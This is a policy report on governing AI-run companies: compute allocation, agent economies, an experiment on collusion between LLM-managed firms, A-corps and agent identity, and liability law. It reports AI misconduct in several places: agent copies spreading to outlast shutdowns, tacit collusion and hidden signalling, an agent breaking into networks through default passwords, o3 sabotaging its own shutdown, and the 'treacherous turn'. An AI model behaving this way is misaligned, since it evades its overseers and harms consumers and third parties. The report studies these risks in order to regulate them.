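Suppose an agent has ten copies and hosting companies close two a week. If a new copy costs $40 to set up, the agent needs $80 a week to replace them, on top of its running costs. Faster shutdowns or more expensive servers could make this unaffordable, so hosts do not have to find every copy at once to stop the agent.

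Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make such agents rarer but cannot prevent them entirely, because an agent can spread across companies and countries. That seems right for an agent that sells digital services anonymously. A business like Wren has more to lose by moving, because hospitals know its name and pay into a known account.

Whether the developer can stop the copies also depends on how they hold their money. If all of them draw on a wallet they share with the developer, the developer can stop them by emptying it. If each has its own wallet, nobody can stop them this way. A third option is for each copy to keep enough to run and pay part of its surplus to the developer, who then profits but can't cut the copies off. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them. A law on AI organisations could require the shared wallet, at least while a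 company is on trial.

### Quotas, prices and auctions

When there is not enough computing power for everyone, somebody has to decide who gets it. Suppose 100 processor-hours are available tonight and three companies want 60 hours each. An hour is worth $5 to Wren, $3 to Finch (the proofreading service) and $1 to a third company, Heron.

**Fixed quotas** give each company a third of the hours, which produces about $300 of value. Quotas are simple, and they limit how much any one agent can do if it goes wrong. But Heron gets as many hours as Wren, which has a more valuable use for them. If the companies could trade their quotas, Heron would sell its hours and the total value would rise to $420. Today's suppliers mostly prevent such trades. *ClawCoin* (2026) points out that agents cannot transfer their allowances of model use to one another or move a prepaid balance to another supplier, and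 proposes a digital currency tied to the cost of using models.

**A fixed price** lets buyers choose, but the seller has to guess the right price. At $2 an hour, Wren and Finch ask for 120 hours and some requests go unmet. At $4, only Wren buys and 40 hours go unused.

**An auction** sets the price from the bids. If the companies bid what an hour is worth to them, Wren gets 60 hours, Finch gets 40 and the total value is again $420. The price is the highest losing bid, $3 an hour. Economy of Minds also gave each turn to the highest bidder, but these companies have separate owners and unequal funds.

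These totals measure value by willingness to pay. If Heron translates medicine leaflets for a charity, it may bid $1 because that is all it has. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents wallets to rent processors and hire other agents, so that they no longer depend on human sponsors. Such a system would free rich agents from their sponsors much sooner than poor ones.

### An economy of their own

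*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, contains the fullest proposal for dealing with unequal funds. It describes markets in which agents trade with one another as a "sandbox economy", which is different from Delaware's regulatory sandbox. Such an economy can grow by accident or by design. It can also be more or less "permeable", depending on how much it and the human economy can affect each other.

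In a completely open agent economy, AI agents take part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to emerge by default, and they worry about crashes. Share prices collapsed suddenly in the "flash crash" of 2010, and researchers think automated trading made it worse. In an open agent economy, a similar failure could spread to human businesses within minutes.

A completely closed agent economy would be useless, because no customer could get anything out of it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, with human oversight of exchanges into dollars. Suppose Wren buys its computing power with agent credits. If the price of the credits collapsed, Wren might miss a deadline, but the crash could not empty the hospital's bank account.

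The barrier is hard to maintain because no single company controls it. Each company gains by connecting its agents to customers with real money, even if all of them would be safer with some separation. The business trials of 2026 show companies moving away from separation, since their agents had bank accounts and sold to the public from the start.

### Equal budgets and their problems

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user in a designed market the same amount of agent currency. The users' agents would then bid for computing power, data and priority. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" for whether a division is fair was to ask whether anyone would prefer someone else's share to their own.

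Suppose Wren and a rival are bidding for 100 hours of computing and 100 units of data. Wren mostly needs computing and the rival mostly needs data, so each spends 80% of its credits on the resource it needs most. They receive shares of each resource in proportion to the credits they spend on it.

| | Wren's computing | Rival's computing | Wren's data | Rival's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 100 credits | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
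| Wren has 100, the rival 900 | 31 | 69 | 3 | 97 |

The bidding rules are the same in both rows. With equal budgets, neither organisation would want to swap allocations. When budgets are unequal, the rival gets more than twice as much computing power as Wren, although it values it much less. Wren would want to swap, so the auction fails the envy test.

Tomašev and colleagues raise objections to their own proposal. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or do more with what it wins, so equal budgets do not guarantee equal chances. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would be left out unless another system covered them. Ideas of fairness differ between cultures, and a fair division can produce less in total than an unfair one.

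Fake identities are an even more basic threat. If every account gets 100 credits, a rival with nine accounts gets 900, which creates exactly the situation in the second row of the table. Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that a unique human stands behind each account, using either an iris scan or a web of people who vouch for one another. That could work for personal assistants, but it works less well for companies because one person can legally own many of them. The credits would have to go to the companies' ultimate owners instead.

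They also propose digital credentials, signed records of things like completed deals, which a regulator could revoke. If suppliers refused to deal with agents that had no credentials, revoking them would cut off an AI organisation's computing power, data and customers all at once. This would be the strongest sanction available, and an innocent company would need a quick way to appeal.

### From scarcity to collusion

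In the simulations in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating produced goods, traded them and negotiated access to opportunities without being told to pursue economic goals. Masumori and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation of their own in which agents short of resources sometimes attacked competitors instead of doing their assigned tasks.

Rivals can also stop competing. Suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the firms' total output.

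| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 |
| They collude | 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 |
| One colludes, the other cheats | 22.5 and 33.75 | 43.75 | 759.4 and 1,139.1 |

When the firms compete, each does best by making 30 units if the other also makes 30. If both cut output to 22.5, they raise the price and each earns 112.5 more per round. Their customers lose 787.5 because some pay more and others stop buying, and this loss is 3.5 times the firms' combined gain.

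Each firm could earn 126.6 more for one round by cheating on the arrangement. But if its rival then went back to competing, the cheating firm would lose 112.5 in every later round, so two rounds would wipe out the gain. Two programs that remember past rounds can learn this without communicating. Pierucci and colleagues argue in theoretical work that each agent may be faithfully pursuing its assigned goal and that the harm comes from how well the agents do so, which means that checking each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

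To stop the firms from colluding, a rule has to make collusion cost each firm more than 112.5 a round on average. If a monitor catches a quarter of collusive rounds, the penalty for each firm has to exceed 450 per round caught.

### An experiment in enforcement

In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether an enforced rule could break up this kind of collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much to produce of two products. They could see past prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept notes on their plans, but could not send each other messages. When they colluded, they mostly did so by dividing the market, with each firm taking over one product.

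The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban. In the third, the firms were subject to the researchers' governance graph, a public file that lists each firm's possible statuses and what moves it from one to another.

Enforcement starts with a detection program that uses fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks for warning signs such as firms changing output together, outputs that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product and a firm concentrating on a single product. A second program then applies the penalty set out in the graph and logs it. A firm's status moves from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that behaves competitively for two rounds earns a credit it can use to reduce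 a fine. Every round, both firms receive a notice of their status and how to improve it.

The researchers used three models, both alone and in mixed pairs, and ran each condition 90 times.

| | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

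The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's average collusion score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

The threat of penalties alone did not make the firms behave. The graph issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one of these in 81 of the 90 runs. An enforcer that checked the market once a year would probably have achieved much less.

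There are two reasons to be careful with the result. First, the detector and the final score both measure how far one firm dominates a product and how far each firm specialises, so firms could improve their scores by avoiding those patterns while keeping prices high in another way. However, total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests a real change, though fines may account for part of the fall. Second, the main comparison introduced fines and regular notices together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A condition with notices but no fines would help to separate their effects.

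The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that it had only two firms and no contracts, private information or new competitors. They also acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just under fixed thresholds. In a real market, high prices can attract a new competitor that breaks up the collusion, or the colluding firms may find ways to keep newcomers out.

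Collecting the money was easy too, because the program deducted fines before the firms received their profits. A real authority might take years to prove its case, and by then an AI company could have paid its profits to its owner and dissolved. Suspension has another drawback when a market has only two firms. If one of the firms in the earlier example had to stop producing, the other would become a monopolist, charge 55, the same price customers paid under collusion, and earn 2,025 a round.

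### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still requires some contact between the firms. A firm that watches its rival's prices and decides alone to match them is generally acting legally in both places.

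An agreement between people to fix prices is illegal even if they use software to carry it out. In 2015 an American who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to doing this. The law could probably also cover two AI managers that sent each other messages agreeing to charge 55, since contract law already treats an agent's promises as its company's. Courts have had little chance to decide this. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents could hide such messages in the timing of their price changes or the wording of product descriptions.

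Companies that use the same pricing software are a harder case. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it private data and let its software recommend rents. If rival AI companies share information through a common supplier, that supplier can connect them even if they never communicate directly. But two companies that only use the same language model may make similar choices without sharing any information.

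The two firms in the experiment exchanged no messages and shared no pricing service, so the ban on agreements probably would not apply to them. It probably also would not apply if one person owned ten translation companies and had copies of one manager set all their prices, because American law generally treats companies under one owner as a single firm that cannot conspire with itself. Laws against monopolies might apply to the ten companies, but only if together they dominated the market.

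Legislators could ban collusive prices even where there is no agreement, but collusion would be hard to prove. Two firms with the same costs would also charge the same price if they were competing, so a regulator who sees both charging 55 can't call the price collusive without knowing that a unit costs 10. The researchers knew the costs because they had set them. A regulator would need the companies' accounts and the agents' logs, and a law for AI-run companies could require them to keep both.

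The operator of an online marketplace could act much faster, because it sees every offer and can hold back a seller's money. But it may not want to. In the two-firm example, an operator that takes a percentage of sales earns slightly more from collusion, because total sales are worth 2,475 a round when the firms collude and 2,400 when they compete. A regulator would have to require the operator to monitor for collusion and check that it did.

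Whoever enforces the rule should give a company little credit for telling its agent not to collude. Such an instruction takes little effort to write, and in the experiment severe collusion still occurred in 40 of the 90 runs that included one.

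## How can a court tell which AI organisation acted?

A fine deters a firm only if it falls on the firm that broke the rule. The simulated market had two firms with fixed names, so the enforcement program could always identify which one to fine. A court dealing with real AI agents may find that the agent responsible has copied itself, merged with others or stopped existing. The most developed answer is the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), a company that people own and AIs run, and that acts in law only through a digital certificate. A-corps would make it much easier to trace a contract or a payment to an owner, but would help less when an agent does harm without using a certificate. There is little evidence yet for the larger claim that they would turn shifting groups of AIs into stable agents that respond to the law.

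### A break-in with no culprit

Arbel and colleagues introduce the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder's phone offers to speed up his internet connection, and he taps "Yes". A Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the connection and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7. Cheap Qwen agents test the router and look at nearby networks, while Alexa, which manages the house, coordinates. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. One or more of the AIs got in by entering default passwords.

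The householder asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted a network-mapping service called MeshBoost, and something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes. MeshBoost insists that its AIs only pass on users' data. The Qwen agents no longer exist. Nobody claims the agent that used Claude's name, and the name proves little because any program can use it. A stranger may have set a trap for innocent agents, a developer may have been careless, or there may have been only a series of small mistakes. A court cannot consider who was negligent until it knows whose agent did what.

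Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entire July break-in at the company to an autonomous agent system, which took thousands of separate actions from many short-lived virtual machines. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company did not yet know which language model the agents ran on, or whether it was one that anybody can download. The agents were eventually traced to OpenAI, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that agents could be much harder to trace if the person they work for hides the evidence.

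### Two kinds of identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. *Thin identity* ties an AI's act to a human principal, much as banks check who their customers are. In the story, the FBI would learn from it whose agent approved the route. Even honest people have some reason to resist thin identity, because anyone who uses agents risks being sued and is safer if the agents are hard to trace.

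*Thick identity* picks out a lasting agent with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can change what it does. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law needs to tell them apart. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it, so the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

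An AI copy whose goal is that users get help may not mind which copy helps them, but one whose goal is to help its own user may treat other copies as rivals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that some models give weight to the survival of their copies, but o3 dates from 2025, and the change in wording affected no other model in the tests.

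Counting agents is difficult for practical reasons too. One task may involve dozens of copies, or models from several companies working as a team. An owner can replace an agent's model, instructions and memories one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Some agents last only seconds. Nobody can read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers that make up its model. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) finds that much of the literature assumes some answer to what counts as one model but has no framework for reaching that answer.

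This affects proposals to give AI systems a legal status of their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) considers creating legal persons for "suitably advanced, individuated AI systems". Somebody would first have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. The A-corp avoids that decision because the law deals with the company, whatever is running inside it.

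### How an A-corp would work

Suppose Wren Translations were an A-corp. Ines registers it and discloses that she owns it. If she sells Wren, the sale takes effect only once the registry records it. Like other companies, Wren is a legal person, and Ines has limited liability by default.

Wren also has a pair of digital keys. The private key, which Wren keeps secret, produces signatures that nobody else can feasibly forge. The public key, which the registry publishes, lets anyone check those signatures. Ines gives the private key to the AI manager. A contract or payment counts as Wren's only if it carries a valid signature.

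The manager can then issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One token might let an agent read the medical glossary but spend nothing, and another might let an agent spend up to $100 on proofreading until Friday. The manager can cancel one token without affecting the others, as a firm cancels a single employee's login after someone steals her laptop. A court can trace each signature to a token, the token to the master key, and the master key to Wren and Ines.

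The registry could also publish the limits. A supplier's software would check them in a fraction of a second, and a purchase over the limit would fail like a card payment over a credit limit. A deal within the limits would bind Wren whatever the manager had intended. Wren could not argue that a junior agent had exceeded its job description, because the law would not recognise the junior agent.

This would have prevented the dispute over the translator's $4,000, but only if Ines had kept the master key and given the manager a token limited to $1,000 a job. An AI that holds the master key can spend Wren's money as it likes. Under the proposal, the owner decides who holds that key, and an owner who wants to be left alone will probably give it to the AI.

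In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary by the same three professors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the government issues the key. If officials kept a copy, a signature would no longer prove that Wren had signed. The usual solution is for the company to generate both keys and register only the public one.

None of this needs new technology. Web browsers already check websites' identities in much the same way, billions of times a day. Arbel and colleagues also see no need for a blockchain, because blockchains were designed to keep governments out and users anonymous, and an A-corp is meant to do the opposite.

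Making people use the system is harder. Some suppliers would insist on dealing with an A-corp because they could sue it, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the car's operator. A dishonest agent can invent credentials, the two sides of an illegal sale both prefer anonymity, and an honest business may skip checks because they cost money. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to act through A-corps for anything economically significant, and to require businesses to verify the certificates. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

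The summary uses Argentina's bill to show why the registry matters. The bill would make an automated company pay for the harm its agents cause, but the professors write that without registered keys, a victim could not identify which company to sue. Naming a company's ultimate owners, as President Milei has promised, helps only after the victim has identified the company.

### From a registered company to a coherent agent

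A register of keys and owners provides thin identity. The argument for thick identity starts from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an AI agent needs resources for any goal it might have, and above all needs computing power, without which it cannot run. The rest of the argument goes like this:

1. Agents hold their resources through A-corps, where courts can seize them.
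2. An A-corp's manager therefore has reason to avoid lawsuits, and to give power only to agents that share its goals.
3. Managers that choose badly lose the money to agents with other goals, and their A-corps fail.
4. The surviving A-corps each behave like a single agent with stable goals, and the law can influence them by threatening their assets.

Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The first holds the A-corp's key and cannot tell whether the second is an ally or a rival, so it lets the second book a taxi to the airport. It gives the second more freedom only as trust grows, much as human founders do with new employees. Outsiders don't need to know how many AIs are inside the company or what each one is trying to do.

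Agents need computing power, but they do not need an A-corp to get it, since some sellers already accept digital currency from customers who give no proof of identity. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrency. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer A-corps, because a seller can sue an A-corp that doesn't pay. But a seller that takes payment in advance has no need to sue. The pressure on agents to use A-corps would come mostly from governments policing the sellers of computing power.

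It is also unclear how much the manager has to lose, because Ines can withdraw Wren's profits or close the company at any time. If the manager's only goal is to make money for her, it still has reason to protect the assets. If it has a goal of its own, it can use Wren's money for that goal only as far as Ines allows. Arbel and colleagues notice this and suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AIs "salaries", meaning permission to spend part of the company's money on the AIs' own goals. But an owner would have to be very satisfied with her manager to fund goals she had not chosen.

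It is easier to test whether current models respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can watch models adjust as the legal consequences change. The earlier experiment with two colluding firms provides stronger but mixed evidence, since enforcement cut collusion sharply but required hundreds of fines. A manager's memory matters too, because one that forgets its own attendance policy, as Luna did, might also forget which agents it had trusted with the company's money.

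### Does selection reward good conduct?

When managers misjudge, the argument relies on bad A-corps going out of business, which can be slow. An A-corp that starts with $20,000 and loses $500 a month lasts for 40 months, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Selection worked quickly in Economy of Minds, the simulated market in which agents went broke, because tasks were short and the system could check answers immediately, whereas a mistranslated manual may not hurt anyone for years.

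Speed would not help if selection favoured the wrong behaviour. Suppose Wren saves $500 a month by skipping medical checks, and skipping them creates a 1% chance each month of a $600,000 injury. Wren has $20,000, and Ines withdraws the savings as they come in.

| | Monthly effect of skipping the checks |
|---|---|
| Wren's saving | $500 |
| Wren's expected loss (1% of $20,000) | $200 |
| Expected harm to patients (1% of $600,000) | $6,000 |

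Skipping the checks is profitable for Wren but harms everyone else. After a year, about 89 of every 100 companies that skipped them would still be in business, each $6,000 better off than a careful competitor. Wren would need more than $50,000 at risk before the checks were worth their cost. These dollar figures leave out the future business that a failed company loses, which would make skipping somewhat less attractive. Even so, an A-corp can be perfectly coherent and still profit from breaking the law. The argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that A-corps would become coherent than to the claim that they would become law-abiding. Whether they become law-abiding depends on how much money they must hold and who else is liable.

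The problem of the twins can also arise between A-corps. If ten A-corps are run by copies that share a goal and do not care which of them achieves it, seizing one company's assets takes only a tenth of the group's resources, or less if that company has already moved its money to the others. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding a company costs money, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The expense should discourage an A-corp from forming a new company for every small task, but forming ten is cheap. The registry would show that the ten companies had the same owner, but not that copies working for ten different owners had the same goal.

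### Feelings, betrayal and oligarchy

Penalties work on people partly because people feel fear and pain, which software may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that they need only assume that agents act as though they have goals and adjust when incentives change. They note that even *E. coli* bacteria move towards food and away from poison. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) similarly treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can assign without first settling whether an AI is conscious. This is a good answer to the objection about feelings. But a bacterium responds to what is around it now, while the threat of a lawsuit works only on an agent that gives weight to losses months or years away.

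A second objection is that an AI might behave well and keep a clean record until it is powerful enough to misbehave, which AI safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". An A-corp could help it get rich first. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and seize a registered company's assets. An agent that can build wealth lawfully also has less to gain from going rogue, and other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reason to stop it. The point about visible assets is the strongest. The hope that other A-corps would step in is weaker, because if most of them ran on the same few models, they might all go rogue at once.

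A third objection is that successful A-corps might come to own much of the economy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that company status would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues in response that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is whether they do it anonymously or under registered names. Arbel and colleagues add that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as its record improved. They could also require developers to train models in different ways, so that not all A-corps had the same goals. These measures all assume that voters and legislators stay in charge, and LoPucki's account of governments competing for company fees gives some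 reason to doubt that.

### Number plates for agents

A number plate helps the police find a car's owner without making the car a legal person. Several proposals would do the same for AI agents. These identification systems work from outside the agent, whereas much safety research tries to change how agents behave, for example by training them to follow instructions (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

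Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from a workshop in August 2026. A person or company registers an agent with an independent registry and gets an identifier for it. A supplier normally sees only the identifier. If more is at stake, it can ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as which model it uses, what it may do and who it works for. A neutral body could hold the most sensitive details and release them only through a legal process. The system would have to track copies and mergers, and handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

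Checking would be optional, so the system could start without legislation, but an agent could avoid identification by not registering. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes addressing this by rewarding registration. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier, a second tier adds legal protections, and the top tier requires a surety bond, which is money guaranteed in advance to pay claims. Werbach expects the records to make insurance possible, which would give owners another reason to register.

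| Tool | What it tells a court | Money it sets aside for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | What an agent did, under whatever name it used | None |
| Agent ID | Who registered the agent | None |
| Agent ID with a bond | Who registered the agent | The bond |
| A-corp | Which company signed, and who owns it | Whatever the company still has |

Logs are the cheapest tool and the easiest to fake or lose. The householder's log led him to a name that nobody would claim. An ID attached to every entry would have helped him far more. Some designers also want to tie IDs to hardware. A draft standard submitted to the IETF, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, includes a check that each hardware fingerprint is unique and a procedure for transferring an identity. Tying IDs to hardware would make them harder to fake, but agents often change machines, so the transfer procedure would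 have to be very secure.

Desai and Riedl (2026) think ordinary software design already does much to restrain AI agents. In a client-server system, an agent has to send each request to a server, which can refuse it. They say this is arguably a stronger restraint than the law places on a human agent. It works well where a careful company, such as a bank, runs the server. The networks in the story also had a way to refuse strangers, but their owners had never changed the default passwords.

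Legal personhood may be unnecessary for any of this. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan observes that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human office-holders whom a court could question and replace. Personhood alone would provide a name for the lawsuit but no representative, no assets and no way to make the AI stop. She would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars, which require registration and proof of funds and include a power to suspend. Her criticism applies less to an A-corp than to a company with no members, because an A-corp has named owners and may have money. But it does expose a gap, because dissolving an A-corp leaves its software running. A power to suspend the certificate at once would stop the software from signing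 anything more in the company's name.

### Missing, stolen and borrowed signatures

The A-corp's rule that an unsigned act is not the company's act works well for contracts but badly for the break-in that Arbel and colleagues use to introduce it. An agent can enter a default password on a stranger's router without presenting a certificate. If the agent signed an agreement with MeshBoost along the way, investigators could follow that signature. Otherwise, an A-corp could avoid responsibility for its crimes by signing only its lawful acts. A law on A-corps would need a second rule for injuries, making a company responsible for any agent that runs on computing power the company has paid for, with or without a signature. The company that rents out the processors would have to keep records of who paid for what.

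Theft creates the opposite problem, a valid signature from the wrong agent. Suppose a thief copies Wren's master key at 2 a.m. and orders $5,000 of computing at 3 a.m. Ines discovers the theft and cancels the key at 9 a.m., and the thief orders another $8,000 of computing at 10 a.m. Arbel and colleagues would let any holder of the master key act for the company, so on a strict reading of their proposal, the first order binds Wren. The second order fails if the seller checks the registry. If the seller relies on an old copy, it should bear the $8,000 loss.

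This gives Wren a good reason to protect its key, but it is harsher than the American rule for credit cards, which limits a cardholder's loss from a stolen card to $50. A rule that generous would not suit A-corps, because a manager that regretted a deal could claim that someone had stolen the key. Spending limits would help more. A thief with a program could place thousands of orders before Ines woke up, so Wren would be safer if large payments also needed a signature from a second key that she kept.

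Lending is harder to prevent because both sides want it. An agent that cannot or does not want to register could pay an A-corp with a clean record $200 to use one of its tokens. The lender would be liable for whatever the borrower did, which should make it careful about which agents it lends to. But if it lent tokens to 100 agents, paid the $20,000 to its owner and kept almost nothing, it would have little to lose. Owners could rent out A-corps much as nominee directors rent out their names. A court could still trace the signature to the lender and its registered owner, but it would not learn which agent had borrowed the token or what that agent was trying to do, and the lender would have almost no money to pay a penalty.

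## Who pays, and who is punished, when an AI organisation does harm?

The victims of an AI organisation can nearly always sue the company, but a small company may have almost no money to pay them. Under present law, the owner, the developer and whoever deployed the agent mostly pay only for their own faults, and an insurer pays only if somebody bought a policy. Criminal law is even more limited, because a court can fine or dissolve a company but cannot imprison it.

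### What the law asks of each candidate today

Suppose the patient hurt by Wren's pump manual lives in California. Wren is the obvious party to sue. A company is liable for its employees' careless work, but no employee translated this manual, so she would argue that Wren itself was careless to deliver it without a medical check.

That argument should usually work, though cases about machines can go badly for victims. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the case of Wanda Holbrook, a car-plant worker who died in 2015 when a robot entered an area it was supposed to stay out of and crushed her. Her husband sued five robotics companies. The law did not treat the robot's movement as anybody's act, so he had to find an earlier careless act by one of the companies that had led indirectly to her death. One company won without a trial, and by 2021 none of the others had settled. Diamantis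 would treat an algorithm's actions as a company's own if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. Control and benefit are also the legal grounds for holding companies responsible for what their employees do.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers Wren and the developer of the model it runs on, and probably also Ines, who set the manager to work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) lists self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as areas where an AI system's errors can be critical.

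AB 316 changes less than it seems to. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Supporters told the governor, in a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), that the bill only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be. The bill gives the patient no new right to sue, and it doesn't help if the defendant has no money.

Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability. Wren's lawyers cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but they can argue that no sensible business would have expected it to skip a check it had carried out 400 times. The second argument is nearly the same as the first, except that it has some evidence behind it, so the value of AB 316 will depend on how firmly judges separate the two.

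Defendants can also blame other people and companies, and the developer may end up paying most of the damages. Suppose a jury awards the patient $600,000, made up of $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $200,000 for pain and suffering. It puts 90% of the fault on Wren and 10% on the developer. In California, a court can make each defendant at fault pay all of the financial losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If Wren has no money, the developer could owe $420,000, which is the full $400,000 plus 10% of the $200,000.

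The patient must first show that the developer did something wrong or sold a defective product. The developer could answer that it sells a general-purpose model and warned customers to check medical translations. American courts have long disagreed over whether software is a "product", though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software.

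Ines has limited liability as Wren's owner, but as the person who deployed the agent she is liable for her own carelessness. If she told the manager to save money by dropping the medical checks, the patient could sue her personally. If she did nothing, the patient would have to show that she had a duty to supervise the agent and neglected it. An owner who stays away is therefore harder to hold liable than one who gets involved.

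An insurer normally pays only what its customer legally owes, and only for the risks in the policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to ordinary business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Wren might learn only after the accident that it had no cover.

### Why a small company takes large risks

Wren would be judgment-proof against the $600,000 claim, and its lack of money also affects how it behaves before any harm occurs. Suppose Wren has recovered and has $150,000 in net assets (what it owns minus what it owes). It can earn an extra $50,000 by translating a chemical plant's emergency manual without an expert check. There is a 1% chance that a mistake will contribute to an accident causing $20 million in harm.

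*expected harm = 1% × $20,000,000 = $200,000*

*Wren's own expected loss = 1% × $150,000 = $1,500*

The second figure applies if Ines has already taken the $50,000 out of the company. Skipping the check causes four times as much expected harm as it earns, but it still leaves Wren and Ines about $48,500 better off on average. Wren would need to have more than $5 million at risk before skipping the check lost them money on average.

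Companies run by people have the same incentive, but their managers can go to prison and usually have careers and professional licences to lose. Wren's manager faces none of these penalties and is easy to copy. If Ines owned 50 companies that each took this risk once, she would collect $2.5 million, and there would be about a 40% chance of at least one accident if the risks were independent. The risks probably wouldn't be independent, because 50 copies of one manager are likely to make the same mistake.

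### Delaware's shield and its exceptions

The Delaware House of Representatives draft begins with ordinary limited liability, so an AIC's member does not owe the company's debts just because it is the member. If Wren were an AIC, its member would be Wren Holdings, the company through which Ines owns Wren.

The draft would also give Holdings some extra protection. Victims sometimes reach an owner's money by arguing that the company was only the owner's tool or acted as the owner's agent. Under the draft, neither argument would be enough on its own if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the harmful act.

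Holdings loses its protection, however much capital Wren has, if it used Wren for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it caused or allowed Wren to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside Wren's stated purpose. The definition of "willful" covers what most people would call carelessness, because it is enough that the violator *should* have known that the law prohibits this kind of conduct. But Holdings must also have "used" Wren to break the law, and it could deny having done so if the manager had decided alone to send out false invoices.

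Holdings also remains liable under other law for its own actions. For example, the patient could claim that Holdings was careless to choose an agent with a record of skipping checks.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present a failure to capitalise the company as a further exception to the shield, but the draft's wording is weaker. If Wren has too little capital, the patient can again argue that Wren was Holdings' tool or agent, though she still has to win that argument. American courts are generally reluctant to make owners pay on such grounds.

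### Would the owner have to pay a large judgment?

Another part of the draft might make Holdings pay far more, because it requires the member to add capital "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. The member owes this money to the AIC, and any creditor of the AIC can enforce the debt. A court judgment against the AIC counts as a liability in the capital test.

Suppose the chemical plant accident happens and a court orders Wren to pay $20 million. Wren had $150,000 in net assets, so it is $19.85 million short. If the state's minimum capital is $100,000, Wren needs more than $19.95 million to pass the test again. Read literally, the draft requires Holdings to contribute that money and lets the victims sue to enforce the requirement. Holdings would have less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC.

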